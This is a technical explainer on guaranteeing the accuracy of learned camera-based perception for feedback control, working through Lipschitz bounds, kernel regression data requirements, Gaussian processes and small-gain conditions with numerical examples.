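An engineer can calculate a guaranteed Lipschitz constant for the perception map alone from its weights. The simplest method multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch distances. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches distances, so it doesn't increase the product.

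The product of the layer norms can be a very loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. A small network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x unchanged, so its true constant is 1. Each of its two layers has norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten copies in a row still return x, but the product is 1,024. Tighter methods account for which units can be active together. In 2020, Knuth and colleagues found that one such method could not handle networks as large as theirs and that more scalable methods gave looser bounds.

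Even an exact constant for the network would not be enough to bound the slope of the perception error, because the error also depends on the observation map. If p has constant L_p and q has constant L_q, the error p(q(x)) − x has a constant of at most L_p L_q + 1. For a perfect perception map, p(q(x)) = x, so L_p L_q must be at least 1 and the calculated bound is at least 2, although the true slope of the error is 0. With S = 2 in place of 0.4, the certified radius in the example shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. The calculation does not account for training, which keeps the error small by making p undo q. A constant for the network is more useful against pixel noise, where only p matters. In the car simulation of *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, the network has an estimated constant of 0.05, so depth noise of size 0.25 causes an output error of at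 most 0.0125.

### Two poses with the same image

A frozen camera provides a benchmark for S. The image stays the same while the vehicle moves, so the perception output does too, and the error changes by exactly the distance travelled, giving a slope of 1. If S is 1 or more for a perception map, the lemma gives no better bound at a new position than it would for a frozen camera with the same training error.

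The same calculation applies to two poses that produce the same image, as in the blank tunnel. The slope between them is again 1, so if a slope bound below 1 is valid, no other position within distance r of the training point produces the same image as it.

Two junctions that look identical may be further apart than r. If the training data include both, at least one has a large training error and is excluded from the certified region. If the data include only one, the other is excluded because it has no training point nearby. The region is therefore still correct, although a single image is not enough to determine which junction the car has reached.

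Dean and Recht require more than unique images. They assume that the observation map and its inverse both have Lipschitz constants:

distance between images ≤ L_g × distance between poses

distance between poses ≤ L_h × distance between images

A large L_h means that distant poses can produce nearly the same image. The paper's error bound contains L_h, which the paper describes as difficult to measure. The perception map and controller work without the value of L_h, but computing the bound requires it.

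### Distance between images

These constants depend on how one measures the distance between two images. Dean and Recht use the Euclidean distance between raw pixel values, which can be a poor measure of movement. If an image shows a single white pixel on a black background and the camera turns so that the dot moves by one pixel, two pixel values change by 1 and the distance is √2. If the dot moves by 100 pixels, the distance is still √2. A perception map that compares images this way can detect that the dot has moved but not how far.

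With a blurred dot, the distance between images keeps growing as the dot moves, until its old and new discs no longer overlap. Dean and colleagues used a blurry white circle for their simplest experiment, where a linear perception map was good enough. For street scenes, Dean and Recht also tried blurring the images, filtering them for edges and comparing features from a pretrained network, but observed no benefit over raw pixels. Lemma 3.1 doesn't require choosing how to compare images because it measures distance between states.

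### Edges and blocked views

At the edge of an object, a small camera movement exposes new background. In an infinitely sharp image, the exposed area grows in proportion to the movement, so the Euclidean distance between the images before and after grows with the square root of the movement. The slope of this square root is infinite at zero. Real pixels average the light over their area, which makes the slope finite but still large.

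The slope also depends on how close the objects are. If a camera has 400 pixels across a 90-degree view and moves sideways by 10 cm, a point 40 metres away shifts by half a pixel, while a point half a metre away shifts by 40 pixels. An engineer therefore cannot trust a slope estimate from a drone at 40 metres when the drone is beside a wall, and would need separate estimates for open and cluttered areas.

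An object that fills the view causes a different problem, because the image may change smoothly but contain little information about position. In Dean and Recht's drone simulation, SLAM had large errors only where a tall building blocked the downward view. For the car, the large errors occurred where a wall and a statue blocked the view. The robot arm's orientation error also rose sharply when a planner that ignored the limits of the training data moved the duck out of view.

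### Failed feature matching

The output of some perception maps can jump even when the image changes smoothly. Visual odometry, as Dean and colleagues use it, finds the stored image most like the current one, matches features such as corners between the two, and calculates the camera pose that best aligns them. A slight movement can change which stored image is chosen or which features match, making the estimated position jump. Dean and Recht found that this method had very small errors at many positions, but large errors scattered among them where matching failed. Methods that average over similar training images had smoother errors.

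A slope bound can hold despite some jumps in the error. With S = 0.4, an error that has stayed constant up to a distance of 0.1 from the training point can jump there by up to 0.04. A failed match can put the estimated position metres from the true one, and a jump that large would violate the bound for any useful S.

Dean and colleagues plotted test error against distance to the nearest training point for a linear map, a feature-based method and a neural network. They report that the errors of all three stayed within a slope bound. They acknowledge that visual odometry may not be smooth when matching fails, but they observed safe behaviour with their robust controller and suggest that matching did not fail. Their plots of tracking error show only medians and quartiles over 200 runs. Matching could have failed in 40 of those runs and still left the medians and quartiles at ordinary values,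 so the plots alone cannot rule out such failures.

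## Noisy labels and the amount of data a bound needs

The smoothness bounds assume that the position recorded with each training image is exact. If the recording sensor can be off by 10 cm, the true error at a training point can exceed the measured one by 10 cm, and the engineer has to add 10 cm to every bound built on it. The certified error therefore can never fall below the sensor's error. Averaging many labels can bring the certified error below that limit, because independent errors partly cancel, and Dean and Recht work out how much data that takes.

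They assume that a simple second sensor is available during training. It reports the coordinates that the camera is supposed to deliver, plus noise:

y = C x + η

The noise has mean zero, is independent from one reading to the next and never exceeds σ in any coordinate. The zero-mean condition is important. For example, a satellite receiver among tall buildings picks up reflected signals, which can push its readings in the same direction every time the vehicle returns to a spot. The average of such labels converges to a wrong position, and the training data don't reveal the error.

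### A weighted average of nearby labels

The perception map in their proof is the Nadaraya–Watson regressor, which averages the labels of the training images that resemble the current one. (Dean and Recht write ĥ for this map and p for the number of coordinates it estimates.) For T training images z₁ to z_T with labels y₁ to y_T,

ĥ(z) = (κ₁ y₁ + … + κ_T y_T) / s(z)

s(z) = κ₁ + … + κ_T

Each weight κ_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the distance between z_t and the current image z. The weight is zero when this distance exceeds the bandwidth γ. The simplest choice is a weight that declines linearly with distance, so an image at half the bandwidth has weight 0.5. The sum of the weights, s(z), measures how well the training data cover z. When s(z) is zero, no training image is close enough to z and the map outputs 0.

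Suppose the scalar system is at x = 0.5, the bandwidth is 0.1, and the distance between two images equals the distance between the positions they show. Three training images are within the bandwidth of x, at 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55, so their weights are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. If their labels are 0.45, 0.47 and 0.56, the estimate is 0.746/1.5, or about 0.4973.

The error of −0.0027 is the sum of an approximation error of −0.0047 and an error of 0.0020 from the noise in the labels. The approximation error arises because the three positions are not centred on 0.5, so the same weights would give 0.4953 even with exact labels.

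Dean and Recht bound the approximation error and the noise separately. Any image with positive weight lies within γ of z. The inverse observation map has Lipschitz constant L_h, so that image's position lies within γL_h of the true position. The approximation error is a weighted average of these deviations, so it is also at most γL_h. The noise part is a weighted average of numbers no larger than σ, so it is at most σ. The total error therefore has a deterministic bound of γL_h + σ wherever s(z) is positive.

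Statistics improves on the σ. If each noise term has variance v, the weighted average has variance v (κ₁² + … + κ_T²)/s². No weight exceeds 1, so the sum of the squares is at most s and the variance at most v/s. The coverage s thus acts like the number of labels in an ordinary average, and the noise shrinks as 1/√s. Lemma 1 turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for an image z fixed in advance, where h(z) is the true value of the estimated coordinates:

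‖ĥ(z) − h(z)‖ ≤ γ L_h + (σ/√s) √log(p²√s/δ)

For γL_h = 0.05, σ = 0.1, s = 100, p = 2 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.3 and the noise term 0.029, so the bound is about 0.079. The bound without statistics would be 0.15. With little coverage the order reverses: for these values of p and δ, the noise term drops below σ only once s exceeds about 7. (The proof also uses s ≥ 1, although the lemma asks only that s be nonzero.)

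The logarithm accounts for the weights' dependence on earlier noise as well as the usual safety margin. During training, the controller also uses the noisy sensor to steer the vehicle, so an error in one reading influences where the camera takes its next images. The weights in the average therefore depend on earlier noise, and a textbook inequality for independent terms with fixed weights does not apply. Dean and Recht use an inequality that requires only that each new noise term have mean zero given everything that happened before it.

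An engineer can compute s(z) for any new image without knowing where the camera is. If s falls from 100 to 10, the bound in the example rises from 0.079 to 0.13, and the controller could slow the vehicle down or switch to another sensor. This warning fails when an unfamiliar place looks like a familiar one. Coverage is then high even though the estimated position is wrong, which means the assumed L_h was wrong.

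### Choosing the bandwidth

A narrow bandwidth keeps the approximation error small but leaves few labels to average. With two coordinates and evenly spread data, s grows with the square of the bandwidth. Starting from the example:

| γL_h | Coverage s | Noise term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 6.25 | 0.105 | 0.118 |
| 0.025 | 25 | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.015 | 0.115 |

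The smallest bound, about 0.075, lies between the two middle rows. With four times as many images, the best bandwidth is narrower and the bound drops to about 0.054. The extra data halve the noise at any fixed bandwidth, but they lower the bound by less than a third because narrowing the bandwidth adds back some of the noise.

### From one image to every image

The bound in Lemma 1 has a separate probability of failing at each image, and the feedback loop may drive the vehicle to a place where it fails. Dean and Recht solve this problem in their Lemma 4 by using a fine grid of reference images that exist only in the proof.

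The bound has to hold at all H grid images at once. If the bound at each image fails with probability at most δ/H, the probability that it fails at any of them is at most δ. This puts H inside the logarithm, so the bound grows slowly with H. In the example, it rises from 0.079 to 0.092 for 10,000 grid images and to 0.097 for a million.

Between grid images the proof relies on the smoothness of the estimator. When the current image changes slightly, the weights change slightly too, so the noise in the average cannot jump. If L_κ is the Lipschitz constant of the weight function (1 for the linear decline), the noise at z can exceed the noise at a grid image z_i by at most

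(2 σ T L_κ / (s γ)) × distance between z and z_i

Suppose that 120,000 training positions are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, again with image distances equal to position distances. A bandwidth of 0.05 then includes about 300 of them, with a total weight of 100. The factor multiplying the distance to the nearest grid image is 4,800, so keeping this term below 0.001 requires a grid image within 0.0000002 of every possible image. Such a grid has 25 trillion points, which raise the noise term only to 0.063. If s is at least 100 at every grid point, the whole bound is 0.114 at every position in the square simultaneously, which is less than 1.5 times the bound at a single image.

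Dean and Recht mention that the training images could serve as the grid, which would let an engineer evaluate the bound from the data. With these numbers, the nearest training image is typically 0.003 away and the extra term is about 14, so this version of the bound is useless as it stands. But the factor T is very conservative, because it counts all 120,000 images when only those within reach have any weight. Counting only the 300 or so that matter would reduce the term to about 0.04.

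### Driving to random targets

The remaining condition, enough coverage everywhere, depends on how the vehicle moves during training. Dean and Recht propose an algorithm that repeats the following steps T times:

1. Reset the system to a start near the origin. Nobody needs to know the exact start.
2. Draw a target uniformly from a cube that is somewhat larger than the region of interest.
3. Compute inputs that would take the system from the origin to the target in n steps, where n is the number of state variables.
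4. Apply them together with a stabilising controller that reads the noisy sensor, then record the image and the label at the end.

The stabilising controller keeps errors from the unknown start and the sensor noise from growing during the n steps. The scalar system needs only one step. With K = 1.2, a start at x₀ and a reading of x₀ + η, the next position is 1.2 x₀ − 1.2 (x₀ + η) + target, which equals the target minus 1.2η. For σ = 0.1, the vehicle is then within 0.12 of the target.

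These misses are independent of the targets, so away from the edges as many positions move into any small area as move out of it, and the density stays exactly uniform. The density falls near the edges, so the cube of targets has to be larger than the region of interest. To cover positions from −1 to 1 with a bandwidth of 0.05, the targets must reach 1 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 1.17. The main theorem uses a factor of √2 in every direction to be safe. With two coordinates, half the targets then fall outside the region of interest, and with six coordinates seven eighths do.

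Resetting the vehicle makes the samples independent, as the coverage proof requires. If the vehicle can't be reset by hand, Dean and Recht suggest waiting with no reference input until the stabilising controller has brought it near the origin. The scheme suits a drone over an empty field. On a public road, uniformly random targets would include positions in the opposite lane and headings across the traffic, so most car data will have to come from a test track or a simulator.

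### How fast the bound falls

Theorem 1 combines the pieces. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for as long as the vehicle stays within the region of half-width r, the perception error for every image is at most

γ L_h + (σ/T^(1/4)) (√2 r L_g/γ)^(p/4) (√(p log(T²/δ)) + 1)

Here L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the observation map. The first term grows in proportion to γ and the second shrinks as γ^(−p/4), so the best bandwidth makes them about equal. Apart from logarithms, both then fall as

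T^(−1/(p+4))

Halving the error takes 2^(p+4) times as much data, which is 64 times as much for p = 2 and 1,024 for p = 6, the full pose of a camera in space. If one hour of flight were enough to reach a given error, halving that error would take 64 hours with two coordinates and about 43 days with six.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the best rates that any estimator can achieve. For a function of d variables with one derivative, the largest error over a compact region falls at best as

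(log n / n)^(1/(2+d))

for n samples. A bump like those between the grid points in the sin² example explains the exponent. With a slope limit of L, a bump of width γ can be about Lγ high. About nγ^d samples fall on it, and averaging them leaves noise of about σ/√(nγ^d). Nobody can detect the bump while it is smaller than that noise, and the two are equal when γ is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)). Any estimator may miss a bump of this size, whatever its design.

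The number d counts only the coordinates that vary. A camera image may contain 360,000 numbers, but the images in question depend only on p coordinates of the vehicle. They therefore lie on a p-dimensional surface among all possible images, and the data only have to cover that surface. The problem would be hopeless if all 360,000 numbers could vary freely.

Ignoring logarithms, halving the largest error multiplies the data by these factors:

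| Coordinates | Exact labels on a grid | Noisy labels, Stone's optimal rate | Noisy labels, Dean and Recht's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

Label noise accounts for a factor of 4 in every row. The further factor of 4 comes from one step in the proof of the coverage lemma. The proof shows that, with high probability, the images near a given point have a weight of at least m/2, where m is their expected weight and grows in proportion to T. Its last line then replaces m/2 with √m/2, which is a valid lower bound when m is at least 1, but a weaker one. For m = 10,000, this lowers the bound from 5,000 to 50 and makes the noise term ten times larger than necessary. Keeping m/2 would give an exponent of 1/(p+2), the same as Stone's.

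The regressor itself is probably not the reason the bound needs so much data. *Optimal global rates of convergence* shows that kernel estimates such as Nadaraya–Watson reach the optimal rate even for unbounded data. That result is about average squared error, so it supports the same conclusion for worst-case error but does not prove it.

Smoother functions would need less data in high dimensions. For functions with two derivatives, Stone's rates imply that halving the error takes 8 times the data with two coordinates and 32 times with six. Street scenes are probably not that smooth, because edges and blocked views disrupt the first derivative.

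The constants matter as much as the exponents. With linear weights and a bandwidth of 0.05, reaching a coverage of 100 in a cube from −1 to 1 takes 4,000 images for one coordinate, 120,000 for two, 3.2 million for three and 45 billion for six. Recording 45 billion images at ten a second would take 142 years. Dean and Recht acknowledge that the number of images needed grows exponentially with dimension, but say that many problems in robotics have few dimensions. A car on a flat road has three, two for position and one for heading, and recording its 3.2 million images at the same rate would take almost four days.

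For the scalar system with K = 1.2, positions up to 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of 1, the final corollary applies only with about 530,000 images or more. With that many, it guarantees a perception error of at most 0.33, over three times the error of the sensor that supplied the labels. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 550 million images. The actual errors would be far smaller, and the bound of γL_h + σ is available with much less data. The corollary shows that the error and the resulting extra cost of the closed loop go to zero as data accumulate, but it is not a practical way to calculate the error of a particular vehicle.

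### The simulations of 2020

Dean and Recht tested the approach in 2020 in the CARLA simulator, with the drone and the car whose closed-loop failures show how errors compound. Each vehicle collected 2,000 training images, 100 on each of 20 laps. The label noise had a standard deviation of 20 cm for the drone and 11 cm for the car.

The laps followed circles, not the random targets of the sampling algorithm, so the simulations do not test the theorem. They show how the regressor behaves inside and outside a sampled region, and how it compares with three other methods:

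- The Nadaraya–Watson regressor measured the distance between images by raw pixel values. The drone's bandwidth of 25,000 corresponds to a typical difference of 42 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.
- Kernel ridge regression also bases its prediction on similarity to the training images, but it chooses the weights of the labels by solving one system of equations for the whole dataset.
- Visual odometry matched features against a database that Dean and Recht built from the first 200 training images.
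- SLAM used the same kind of matching but started each estimate from the previous frame.

Dean and Recht measured the errors on a grid of 2,500 positions, which for the drone extended 50 metres from the centre in each direction. The two regressors and visual odometry had small errors where the training data were dense and larger errors elsewhere. SLAM was also accurate away from the training data, because the test images extended its map. This advantage depends on visiting the positions in a sensible order, and they scanned the grid column by column.

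For each method, they report the median and 99th percentile error separately for an inner ring well inside the training region and for the area around it. The drone's inner ring, with radii from 37 to 42 metres, contains about 300 of the grid positions. The 99th percentile there leaves out the three largest errors, which a uniform bound would have to cover.

The regressor's formula explains the two crashes in closed loop. As the drone followed its reference out of the sampled ring, fewer and fewer training images were within the bandwidth. Where none remain, the regressor outputs 0, as in the one-dimensional counterexample, and so estimates that the drone is at the centre of the circles regardless of its true position.

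The car's training laps all ran counterclockwise, so the data included roughly one heading for each position. The data therefore covered only a thin sheet in the space of the three coordinates that determine the image, and even a slight turn away from the lap's direction took the car outside it. Repeating the laps at headings ten degrees apart would have required 36 times as many images, or 72,000.

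### Gaussian processes

The main alternative to a Nadaraya–Watson-type bound is Gaussian process regression. It makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression with matching settings, and it also gives a standard deviation at every point, which an engineer can turn into an error bound.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The engineer chooses a covariance function that says how strongly the values at two points go together. Suppose that, before any measurement, the perception error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, and that the covariance between two positions a distance d apart is

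0.01 exp(−d²/(2 × 0.2²))

The 0.2 is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the error stays about the same. If an engineer measures the error at one training point with label noise of standard deviation 0.05, the rules for conditioning Gaussian variables give the true error a standard deviation of 0.045 at that point, 0.07 at a distance of 0.13 and nearly the original 0.1 at a distance of 0.6. The interval that contains the error with probability 95% extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the predicted error. Like the slope bound, it widens with distance from the data.

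The formula contains no Lipschitz constant, but the length scale plays a similar role, and the 95% probability depends on the assumption that the error function is a typical draw from this distribution. Engineers usually fit the length scale to the data, so it cannot account for a flaw that does not appear in the data. If the error is near zero at a training point at 0.49 and jumps to 0.5 in the flawed band around 0.5, the interval in the band still extends only about 0.09 on each side. Once the covariance function is fixed, the interval's width depends on the measurements' locations, not their values, so even a surprising measurement does not widen the interval around it.

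Another version of the theory treats the error function as fixed and assumes a limit on its norm in the space of functions that the covariance function generates. The resulting bounds hold at all points at once. The limit on the norm replaces L and, like L, has to come from somewhere other than the data.

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) add a Gaussian process after an existing perception module. They treat the module as a black box that turns the true state into a perceived state, and they use the Gaussian process to learn the correction from perceived to true state. The Gaussian process therefore takes a few numbers as input instead of an image, and the module can be any neural network.

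Their model does not require every state to produce a different output. If two positions in a blank tunnel, ten metres apart, lead to the same perceived position, the correction is sometimes +5 and sometimes −5 metres. Sun and colleagues treat this spread as noise whose size depends on the perceived state:

correction = r(perceived state) + w

Both r and the logarithm of the standard deviation of w are draws from Gaussian processes. The fitting procedure starts with an ordinary Gaussian process with constant noise, measures how far the data deviate from it in each place, and learns the noise level from those deviations. In the tunnel, the learned standard deviation would be about 5 metres, and the 95% interval would extend 9.8 metres each way from the midpoint and contain both positions. This partly fixes the weakness described above, because large deviations in the data now widen the interval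 nearby.

The noise in the model is still Gaussian, which is a bad fit for a detector that is usually right within centimetres but fails by metres on one image in a hundred. The model also treats the components of the state as independent. The standard computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of samples, and Sun and colleagues say that larger datasets call for approximations.

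### Sampling where the task needs accuracy

The random targets of Dean and Recht cover every part of the region equally, even parts where a rough estimate would do. They name more goal-oriented data collection as future work, and one form of it appeared the same year. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the largest perception error that a safety controller can tolerate at each state x. They simplify the regression bound to

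‖e(x)‖ ≤ L γ + σ/√N(x)

where N(x) is the number of training states within γ of x, and σ now includes the logarithmic factor. If the tolerable error at x is ε(x), the engineer needs

N(x) > (σ/(ε(x) − L γ))²

For σ = 0.3 and Lγ = 0.05, a state with an error tolerance of 0.2 needs more than 4 nearby training states, and one with a tolerance of 0.08 needs more than 100. If the stricter tolerance applies to a tenth of the region and the looser one to the rest, matching the sampling density to the local tolerance takes about 14% of the data needed to sample the whole region at the higher density. Where ε(x) is below Lγ, no number of samples is enough and the bandwidth has to shrink.

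The saving does not change the exponent, so halving the tolerable error within the sensitive tenth still multiplies the data needed there by the same power of 2. Like Lemma 1, the simplified bound holds only at a single point, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues say that extending it to a whole region is not trivial. In their simulation of a Segway, they used 800 images on a regular grid of positions and pitch angles rather than sampling by need, and set the regression's parameters to minimise the average error on held-out images.

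Sun and colleagues tried targeted sampling. Their algorithm fits the Gaussian process and trains a controller that should be safe for every state in the 95% set. If the set is too large for any single input to be safe, the algorithm collects more data and starts again, up to six times. It can identify the perceived state where the problem occurred but not the corresponding true state, so it collects the new data by running the perception module at the centre of the set. If the problem persists, it returns a list of the perceived states affected so that the engineer can improve the perception module there.

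They compared targeted sampling with uniform sampling on a simple vehicle model, a pole balanced on a cart, and a car in CARLA that kept its lane using a neural lane detector. They measured the share of ten-second runs that left the permitted region, starting from points where the system would leave it within a second if the controller did nothing. Without the Gaussian process, the shares were 58%, 85% and 61%, respectively. Both sampling methods produced controllers that coped with the perception errors, but fewer runs failed with targeted sampling for the same number of samples. For the simple vehicle, the targeted samples clustered where the controller needed an accurate estimate.

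Sun and colleagues warn that their 95% coverage applies to each state separately, not to a whole run. A ten-second run at ten images a second involves 100 estimates, so a set that misses 5% of states would miss about five times. The proof that the controller is safe assumes that the set never misses, so the low failure rates are experimental results and do not follow from the 95% coverage.

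## How a controller keeps the system where perception is reliable

All of these error bounds hold only near the training data, so a controller that relies on them has to keep the vehicle there. It can do that only if the perception error is small, because a large error drives the vehicle away from the data. This requirement is circular, since the error stays small only if the vehicle stays near the data.

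Dean and colleagues resolve this circularity with two lemmas. Lemma 3.1 bounds the perception error in terms of the distance from the data, and Lemma 4.1, "Generalization implies closeness", bounds the distance in terms of the error. If each quantity depends weakly enough on the other, the lemmas together bound both at every time step.

### Two inequalities

Choose a training point for each time step, for example the one nearest to where the vehicle should be. Let D be the largest distance, over all time steps, between the vehicle's state and the training point for that step, and let E be the largest perception error. If no training error exceeds R0 and the slope bound S holds out to a distance r from each training point, then

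E ≤ S D + R0, provided that D ≤ r

The second inequality comes from linearity. With linear dynamics and a linear controller, the state is the sum of the path that the system would follow with exact perception and the deviation that the perception errors cause. Let d be the largest distance between the exact-perception path and the chosen training points. Commands and gusts of wind shape that path, so d already includes their effects. The error gain g is the largest deviation that perception errors of size at most 1 can cause. By the triangle inequality,

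D ≤ d + g E

This holds for any sequence of errors, so the analysis can treat the perception error as external noise even though it depends on the state.

Substituting each inequality into the other gives

D ≤ (d + g R0)/(1 − S g)

E ≤ (S d + R0)/(1 − S g)

as long as S g is below 1. The limit on D must not exceed r, or else the slope bound would not apply. Solving that requirement for g gives the condition in Theorem 4.2, the paper's main result:

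g ≤ (1 − d/r)/(S + R0/r)

In the scalar system with K = 1.2, the next state is the command minus 1.2 times the perception error, so the error gain g is 1.2. Suppose the training points are 0.2 apart and the commands stay between the outermost ones. Every commanded position is then within 0.1 of a training point, so d = 0.1. If S = 0.4 and R0 = 0.02, then S g = 0.48. The perception error is at most 0.06/0.52 = 0.115, and the state stays within 0.124/0.52 = 0.238 of the training points, so the slope bound must hold out to at least 0.238. If the engineer has established it only out to 0.2, the theorem requires an error gain of at most 1, and this controller's gain is too high. Placing the training points 0.16 apart would reduce d to 0.08 and keep the state within 0.2 of them.

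The December 2019 preprint, Dean and colleagues' conference poster, and Dean's thesis all give the error bound as (d + R0)/(1 − S g). This omits a factor S in front of d, since (S d + R0)/(1 − S g) follows directly from the two inequalities. For S below 1, the printed bound is valid but looser than necessary, 0.231 instead of 0.115 in the example.

The printed bound can be wrong when S is above 1. An example is the stable system with 0.8 in place of 1.2, a gain of K = 0.2, a training point at 0 and a perception error of −1.5x. Under a constant push of 0.04, the system would settle at 0.1 with exact perception. With this perception map it settles at 0.4, where the error has size 0.6. The printed formula gives an error limit of 0.4, and the corrected one gives 0.6.

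### Why the argument is not circular

The two inequalities do not prove the theorem by themselves, because the first assumes that D is at most r, which is part of what the theorem has to establish. They still allow a case in which the vehicle is far from all training data, its perception fails, and the failure keeps it from returning.

Induction over time steps shows that the state stays within distance r of the data, where the slope bound applies. An image taken at step k affects the input at step k, which affects the state only at step k + 1, so the state at any step depends only on errors from earlier steps. At step 0 no perception error has acted yet, so the distance from the data is at most d. Suppose the distance has been at most (d + g R0)/(1 − S g) at every step up to k. This limit is no larger than r, so the slope bound has applied at each of those steps, and every error has been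 at most (S d + R0)/(1 − S g). By the second inequality, the state at step k + 1 is then within the same limit, so the limit holds at every step.

For the scalar system, the limits develop as follows:

| Step | Distance from training point | Perception error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.231 | 0.112 |
| Eventually | 0.238 | 0.115 |

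Each step multiplies the remaining gap by S g = 0.48. If S g were 1 or more, the increments would not shrink and the limits would grow without bound.

The scalar system passes through exactly these positions when the training point is at 0, the perception error is −0.4x − 0.02, the starting position is 0.1 and the command is a constant 0.1. So no tighter limit can follow from the same values of S, R0, d and g.

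The induction works only if the vehicle starts near the data and disturbances are no larger than d allows for. If the vehicle starts in an unfamiliar place or a gust exceeds the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer holds, and the theorem doesn't imply that the vehicle will return to the region near the data. Smaller gusts that add a disturbance of 0.05 per step raise d from 0.1 to 0.15 and the limit on the distance from 0.238 to 0.335. The limit rises by almost twice the added disturbance because the larger offset also makes perception less accurate.

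### Choosing the feedback gain

In the scalar system, a single perception error of 1 moves the next state by −K. From then on, the effect is multiplied by 1.2 − K at each step. In the worst case, the signs of successive errors are such that all their effects add up:

g = K (1 + |1.2 − K| + |1.2 − K|² + …) = K/(1 − |1.2 − K|)

For the same values of S, R0 and d, the choice of K makes a large difference:

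| K | Error gain g | S must be below | Largest error | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.367 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.136 | 0.291 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.115 | 0.238 |
| 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.29 | no bound | no bound |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | no bound | no bound |

The error gain is smallest at K = 1.2. When K is lower, the effect of an old error lasts too long, and when K is higher, the controller responds too strongly to each new error.

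The gain of 0.367 stabilises the system with the smallest total of squared inputs, so a standard design method would produce it where fuel is expensive. With exact perception, both this gain and a gain of 1.2 work well. If the perception map reports only half the true offset, an error of −0.5x, the offset grows by 1.7% per step with a gain of 0.367 but shrinks by 40% per step with a gain of 1.2.

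No linear controller has an error gain below 1.2 in this system, even if it uses the whole history of perception outputs. If the perception output is always 0, as with a camera frozen on an image of the middle of the lane, the controller does nothing and the offset grows by 20% per step. The perception error is then as large as the offset, so each new offset is 1.2 times the largest error so far. Under a stabilising controller, the effect of the initial offset dies out, so the errors must account for the rest of the state, which requires a gain of at least 1.2.

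The same reasoning applies to any growth factor a of 1 or more. The error gain is at least a, so the slope bound must be below 1/a, and a system that diverges faster without control needs a flatter perception error. A drone's position offset stays the same without correction, so a is 1 and the slope bound must be below 1, which is the error slope of a frozen camera.

### Small gain and its necessity

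The requirement that S g be below 1 is an instance of the small-gain theorem, which states that a feedback loop of two stable components is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. One component is the controlled vehicle, which turns perception errors into deviations, and the other is the perception map, which turns deviations into errors. The usual theorem assumes that both gains hold everywhere, but Dean and colleagues need S to hold only within a distance r of the training points, and they allow for training errors through R0.

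Small-gain conditions have a reputation for caution because they assume that every effect adds up in the worst way. In the scalar system this caution is justified. If K = 1.2 and the perception error is −s x, with a positive number s, then

x(k+1) = 1.2 s x(k)

The offset stops shrinking at s = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, where S g reaches 1, and it grows for any larger s.

A harmless perception map can still fail the condition, because S measures only the size of the slope, not its sign. With K = 0.7, an error of +s x, which exaggerates every offset, leaves the system stable up to s = 2.14, three times the limit of 0.71 in the table. An engineer who knows the sign of the error could use this, but the slope bound does not include that information.

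Proposition 4.4 extends the necessity result to a class of larger systems. The task is to hold the system at the origin, a training point where perception is exact. The designer minimises some cost while keeping the error gain at or below α. Dean and colleagues show that there is then a differentiable error function with slope bound S for which the origin is asymptotically stable (small offsets stay small and eventually vanish) if and only if α < 1/S.

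The proof constructs an error function with slope S = 1/g, where g is the error gain of the controller that is optimal without the limit. If α is at least 1/S, the limit has no effect and the designer ends up with that controller. An error proportional to the state, with suitable signs, then gives the loop an eigenvalue of magnitude 1, so some offsets never decay. Dean and colleagues illustrate this with one axis of the drone and a controller that minimises a quadratic cost.

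The class is restricted to systems in which a constant perception error can produce the largest deviation under the controller without the limit. The scalar system meets this condition for any K between 0.2 and 1.2, because all effects of a constant error then have the same sign. A system fails it if, for example, a single perception error of 1 moves the state by 1, 1 and −1 at the next three steps and has no effect after that. The error gain is then 3, but a constant error of 1 eventually moves the state by only 1. The small-gain condition requires S to be below 1/3, although an error proportional to the state makes this loop unstable only when the error's slope reaches 1/2.

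Dean and colleagues conclude that the conservatism of their approach cannot be reduced in general. Their proposition supports this for a rule that uses only S and g and must cover every linear system. A detailed analysis of a particular vehicle might still justify a larger error gain.

### Designing the responses instead of the controller

An engineer can find the best K by hand for a system with one state and one input. A realistic controller combines many past perception outputs, and the closed-loop response depends nonlinearly on its coefficients. Even in the scalar system, the offset after three steps is (1.2 − K)³ times the initial offset. Such powers make the search for the best coefficients non-convex, so it can have many local optima.

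System level synthesis, which Wang, Matni and Doyle proposed in 2016, avoids these powers by changing the unknowns. Instead of the controller's coefficients, the engineer chooses how the closed loop should respond to disturbances and perception errors, and derives the controller from those responses. For a system that starts at zero,

x(k) = Φxw(1) H w(k−1) + Φxe(1) e(k−1) + Φxw(2) H w(k−2) + Φxe(2) e(k−2) + …

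Here Φxw(t) describes the effect of a disturbance on the state t steps later, and Φxe(t) describes the effect of a perception error. The responses Φuw and Φue describe the same effects on the input. The state and input are linear in all four responses, so convex limits on the state and input become convex limits on the responses.

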